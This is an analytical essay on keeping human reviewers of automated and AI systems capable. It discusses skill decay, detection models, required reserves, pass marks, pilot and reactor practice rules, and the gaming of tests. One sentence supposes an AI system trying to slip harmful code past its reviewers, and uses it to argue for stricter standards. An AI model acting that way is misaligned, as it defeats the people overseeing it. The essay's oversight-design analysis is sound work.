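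Near misses are closer to disasters but harder to count. In January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to preliminary NTSB findings. There was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses.

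This near miss would suit a validation study unusually well because the question and the answer are on record, and video can show the right answer. A company could check a random sample of 1,000 such answers and compare each assistant's error rate with an earlier test score, without waiting for someone to be hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so an illegal pass alone doesn't show who or what was at fault.

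Counts of reported near misses are less reliable, because an attentive team notices and reports more of them. Automatic records avoid that problem but need interpretation. A small study in the Austroads review found that students with worse hazard perception braked harshly more often, but harsh braking is sometimes the safest thing to do, according to the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025). Similarly, a high number of overrides could mean that the overseer is careful or confused, or that the AI is getting worse, so someone has to check which overrides were right.

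A substitute measure is useful only if it rises and falls with the serious failures it stands for. In the Driver2020 trial, learners who used the hazard training reported less speeding, but there was no evidence that offering it prevented collisions. Employers could check their substitutes by seeing whether serious failures are most common in the teams with the most errors found later. They would need a record of enough serious failures to compare teams, which most could build only by sharing records with other employers.

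## How much capacity is enough, and what to do when it is missing

An employer that tests its reviewers has to decide what score is good enough. If oversight stops working below some level of skill, researchers could find that level and employers could keep their reviewers above it. If each loss of skill instead lets a few more errors through, there is no natural minimum, and somebody has to choose one.

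### Sudden collapse or gradual decline

Lin and colleagues, who proposed the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, believe that oversight "often collapses at a threshold". While the AI works, it makes up for what people no longer understand, so small losses go unnoticed. When something unusual happens, people have to work out which assumption failed, and those who have lost too much understanding can't. Lin and colleagues argue for this pattern but don't measure it.

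In the model that Gan and Gan use, detection falls smoothly as a team loses skill. They measure *capability* as what task-specific expertise adds to a team's squared d' when the checker is off. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a team with a capability of 5 catches about 74% of errors. At 4 it catches 66%, at 1 it catches 30%, and at 0 it catches 13%. Later losses reduce detection more, with a drop of 8 percentage points from 5 to 4 and 17 from 1 to 0. A manager who sees little harm from the first losses could therefore badly underestimate the next ones.

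Failures can still look sudden in this model. If an excellent checker masks a slow loss of skill, nobody sees the effect until the checker fails and detection suddenly drops. An abrupt failure at work is therefore not evidence of a threshold.

A deadline could create a real threshold. Suppose a reviewer needs 50 minutes to diagnose duplicate charges, and the bank can't reverse them after an hour. The reviewer would still finish in time if they became 10% slower, but not if they became 25% slower. If diagnosis times vary little, a small loss of skill could make a reviewer who almost always meets the deadline almost always miss it. Gan and Gan's model covers whether people detect an error but not how long they take, so both accounts could be right about different parts of oversight.

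To test whether success falls gradually with skill or drops at a threshold, researchers could measure the unaided skill of a few hundred reviewers, then run each through 20 simulated outages and count how often they find and fix the fault in time. If the decline is gradual, many reviewers will have middling success rates. If there is a threshold, most will succeed nearly always or nearly never, even when their skill scores are spread evenly. A plot of success against skill could miss the threshold, because errors in measuring skill would blur it. If skill is measured as squared d' from 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, its standard error is about 0.8, so a sharp drop at a skill of 2 would look like a slope from about 0.4 to 3.6.

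Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, predict that human capability collapses once AI capability passes a threshold. In their model, people delegate more as the AI's lead over them grows, and delegating makes them forget, which widens the lead. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.16 once AI capability reaches 0.90. Unlike a gradual decline, this collapse would show up as a sudden drop in human capability when AI capability passes about 0.85, and very little recovery after people stop using the AI.

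The evidence for this model is thin. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate in each of four fields to match a single figure, such as the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, so the model was bound to fit. They also fitted it to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, but those data have little to do with overseeing AI. The Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant loss after they stopped using AI, but they may never have delegated enough for this to be a fair test of the model.

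### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers and the checker both provide evidence about whether a change is faulty, so human skill is useful even while the checker works. But extra skill catches few additional errors when the checker is very good. Raising the staff's capability from 1 to 2 catches about 94 more of every 1,000 errors with the weakest of the three checkers, and about 2 more with the best. During an outage, it catches about 143 more, whichever checker has failed.

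Training costs the same in each case. On ordinary days, a manager with the best checker gains almost nothing from training, so outages alone have to justify it. In the illustration, the checker is down 20% of the time, and outages last about eight periods on average. The organisation weighs these factors correctly and chooses the following levels. All the figures are simulated.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
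|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The danger is greatest at the start of an outage. The organisation with the best checker begins retraining at once, and after ten periods it is only about 6 points behind the organisation with the weakest. Its policy is also sensible on average, since over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

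The pattern of outages matters as well as their total length. If a checker is down a fifth of the time in many short outages, training that starts when it fails may take effect too late to help, but the same training is still useful if the outages are rarer and longer. In the model with the intermediate checker, combining short outages into fewer, longer ones raises the value of a first unit of capability during an outage from 2.46 to 4.38.

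The main result depends on a better checker making the reviewer's skill less valuable. It doesn't hold for tools that make expertise more valuable, and it can fail even in the model if the organisation's limit on false alarms is below about 2.3% of sound work. A reviewer then needs a lot of evidence before rejecting anything, and a weak checker may supply just enough for the reviewer's own evidence to affect the decision.

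### A reserve for the time before training helps

A promise to retrain staff when the checker fails doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill a team needs in reserve. Suppose the team needs a capability of 1, loses 10% of its capability each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. If it starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, and so misses the requirement in three of the four periods. To still have 1 in the last of them, it has to start with

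$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

If a share *q* of capability survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the team must start with its minimum capability divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1. The team needs a smaller reserve if trainees are already on the way. If they add 0.2 one period after the failure, the team can start at about 1.15. The reserve can also be smaller if checking by hand during the outage keeps skills fresh, or if the outage ends early.

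The 10% loss and the four-period delay are invented to show the method. An employer can estimate the delay from how long past trainees took to become competent. The rate of loss is harder to estimate because measuring it requires repeated unaided tests.

### The cheapest level and a guaranteed minimum

An organisation that minimises its expected costs weighs each outage by its likelihood, whereas a guaranteed minimum capacity applies in every outage, however rare. For example, a bank's payment checker might fail once in ten years, and untrained reviewers might then let through £500,000 more in losses than trained ones. Training would therefore save an average of £50,000 a year. If it costs £80,000 a year, going without it is cheaper, but a rule that reviewers must always catch half of all errors could still require the training.

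In Gan and Gan's illustration, organisations using either of the two weaker checkers already keep enough skill, so a rule of this kind adds nothing to their costs. It adds about 15% to the costs of an organisation using the best checker.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. But with a guaranteed minimum, nobody has to estimate how often rare outages occur. It also helps when errors and outages coincide, which can happen when one software update both breaks the checker and introduces faults, or when an attacker waits for an outage. The organisation with the best checker misses fewer than one error in ten on average, but nearly four in five when the checker fails after a long period of working well.

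The model has so far assumed that the organisation bears all the harm its errors cause, but many organisations don't. If reviewers at a payment company miss a fault, customers and shops may bear most of the loss. In the model, if an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. If it bears less than about 3.4%, it doesn't invest in skill. Making the organisation liable for all the harm would correct this incentive, but it may still choose a level of capability below the minimum that a regulator wants.

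### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators avoid the problem of measuring skill by requiring practice. eCFR's *Licenses*, part of the online code of American federal regulations, requires a licensed operator at a nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job. Operators also take written exams and an annual operating test. They practise events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and rarer ones, including the malfunction of an automatic control system, every two years.

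The airline rule in eCFR's *Pilot qualification* is simpler. A pilot needs three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short has to make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

These rules count different things. For pilots who command passenger flights at smaller commuter and charter operators, eCFR's *Pilot qualifications* counts only takeoffs and landings made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule doesn't include that phrase, and an airline pilot can meet it while the autopilot flies nearly all of every trip.

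In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA was "not well positioned" to determine how often they did. FAA officials estimated that automation was on 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The auditors also found that two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

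Pilots' own accounts would not have been a reliable substitute for the missing data. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But their average scores for manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4.

The auditors asked the FAA for standards to judge whether pilots get enough manual practice, and for measures of how well pilots monitor the automation. The FAA pointed to a 2013 rule that added manual flying to simulator training, but declined to base training on such measures. The auditors left both recommendations open. In 2022, the FAA published *Flightpath Management*, which covers manual flying and monitoring but consists of guidance and recommended practices.

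Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules for people who check AI: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for those who fall below the minimum. The right amount of unaided checking would depend on how much skill it preserves. If a team needs a capability of 8.31 and loses 10% of it each period, practice has to add 0.83 each period to make up the loss, which takes 17 sessions if each one adds 0.05. Nobody has measured how much a session of unaided code review adds, and the reactor figure of seven control-room shifts a quarter can't be used to estimate it.

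### Setting a pass mark

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, concludes that human oversight catches their errors only if, among other conditions, overseers have to meet a recorded standard for telling good work from bad. It doesn't provide one. Gan and Gan's method derives a standard from two choices, the share of errors that reviewers must catch and the share of sound work that they may wrongly reject:

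$$d'_{\text{required}} = z(\text{share of errors caught}) + z(1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

To catch 90% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work, reviewers need a d' of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. Squaring this and subtracting 0.25, the score of people with no training in the task, gives a required capability of 8.31. If the organisation can tolerate false alarms on 20% of sound work, a capability of 4.26 is enough.

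A capacity of 8.31 is the minimum during an outage, so the pass mark has to be higher. With the same 10% loss per period and four-period delay, the team needs 8.31 × 1.372, or 11.4, when the checker fails, which corresponds to catching about 96% of errors. A team that barely catches 90% in its annual exam would fall below the target one period into an outage.

The pass mark also needs a margin for chance. In a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items, a reviewer whose true ability is exactly at the 96% level would pass about half the time. To cut that to 5%, the examiner would have to require reviewers to catch roughly 99 of the 100 errors, which would fail many who are good enough. The margin could be smaller if the test were larger or the pass mark applied to the team as a whole.

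The target has to depend on how much harm a missed error would do. If an AI system might be trying to slip harmful code past its reviewers, even one success in ten attempts could be far too many. Catching 99% of errors during an outage, with false alarms on 5% of sound work, requires a capability of 15.5, more than six times that of Gan and Gan's intermediate organisation. In that case, stopping releases during outages probably makes more sense than training people to that level.

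### Training for the test and going through the motions

People prepare for whatever the test rewards. A pilot authorised to evaluate other pilots for the FAA told the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" when someone is grading them, because it lowers the risk of a mistake. The test allows this, so passing it doesn't show that they can fly without the autopilot.

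Predictable tests have a related weakness. A 2013 NASA study cited in the audit tested pilots on abnormal events, both as airlines often script them for training and in less predictable conditions. It found that the pilots' practised responses might not carry over well to real flights. Similarly, a code reviewer who knows that each exam contains one double-payment bug will look for that bug, so the exam may not show whether they can find others.

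Reactor training has a partial safeguard against this, because plants may use a "systems approach to training". Draft rules from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, define this as setting training objectives from an analysis of the job and revising the training based on how people later perform at work. If reviewers' exam scores rise while colleagues keep finding just as many faults in the changes they approve, the training is probably teaching them to pass the exam rather than to review better.

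Simple statistics are even easier to distort than exams. Reviewers who are expected to reject 5% of changes could meet the target by objecting to variable names. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often overseers reject or correct an AI's output, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. It says someone should also review individual cases.

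Lin and colleagues describe how checks turn into rituals. For example, an AI tool might ask reviewers to explain why each change is safe, and after a month they paste in the same sentence every time. Lin and colleagues see this as a rational response to an employer that rewards speed. They recommend asking case-specific questions, and only when a case is new, uncertain or high-stakes. They also recommend giving reviewers credit for time spent checking.

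Boring practice can still preserve a skill. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* calls simulator landings "a routine chore" for international relief pilots, but a pilot who finds them tedious still has to land the simulated plane. Pasting the sentence, by contrast, requires no thought about the code, so it is unlikely to preserve any skill.

### When reviewers fall short

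After a failed test, the employer still has work that needs checking, and the quickest response is often to delay it. A new payment feature can usually wait a day for a qualified reviewer, but a patient with a suspected spinal infection can't. Reviewers could also reject more of the work they are unsure about. In Gan and Gan's model, this raises the intermediate organisation's detection during an outage from 50.0% to 78.9%, but the organisation also wrongly rejects 150 more of every 1,000 sound changes.

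A second check can replace some of the missing skill. For a team that has to catch 90% of errors, adding a tool with a d' of 2 would cut the capability (squared d') the staff need from 8.31 to 4.31. This holds only if the tool keeps working when the main checker fails and its mistakes are independent of the reviewers'.

An employer can also narrow the role. A reviewer who does badly on payment code but well on page layout could keep approving layout changes alone, while a colleague reviews anything that involves money. The first reviewer then sees even less payment code, so the arrangement tends to become permanent unless the employer also provides training.

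Restoring practice suits people whose skills have faded, and it doesn't require them to go back to doing all the work by hand. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. In simulations by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of tasks without AI left people with 92% more capability than they would otherwise have had. The model assumes that practice preserves skill, so employers can't use this result to decide what share of tasks people should do without AI. Employers should retest people on new cases, because attending a course doesn't show that they learned anything. Gaube and colleagues point out that keeping overseers capable takes long-term investment, and they call for a discussion about where to spend it.

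Practice won't do much for a reviewer who finds faults when working alone but defers to the AI when it is on, so the work should be redesigned. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI ask reviewers for their own assumptions before it shows an answer, and that it pass a case to a person when evidence is missing instead of giving a confident verdict. People will bypass these interruptions if there are too many. The employer can also automate less of the task, which gives reviewers back some of their practice.

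If nobody in the role could realistically do the job, the employer should move the responsibility. Lin and colleagues argue that accountability should follow control, so a reviewer who has forty seconds per change should not take the blame for missed faults when a manager set the pace. They would also let an organisation transfer the oversight to a team that can do it. Changing who takes the blame can change who pays for training, though it doesn't catch any errors by itself. In Gan and Gan's model, making an organisation bear all the harm instead of 30% of it more than quadruples the skill it keeps. That skill takes time to build, so an employer that has no capable reviewer, second check or safe way to wait should suspend the service until it has one of them.
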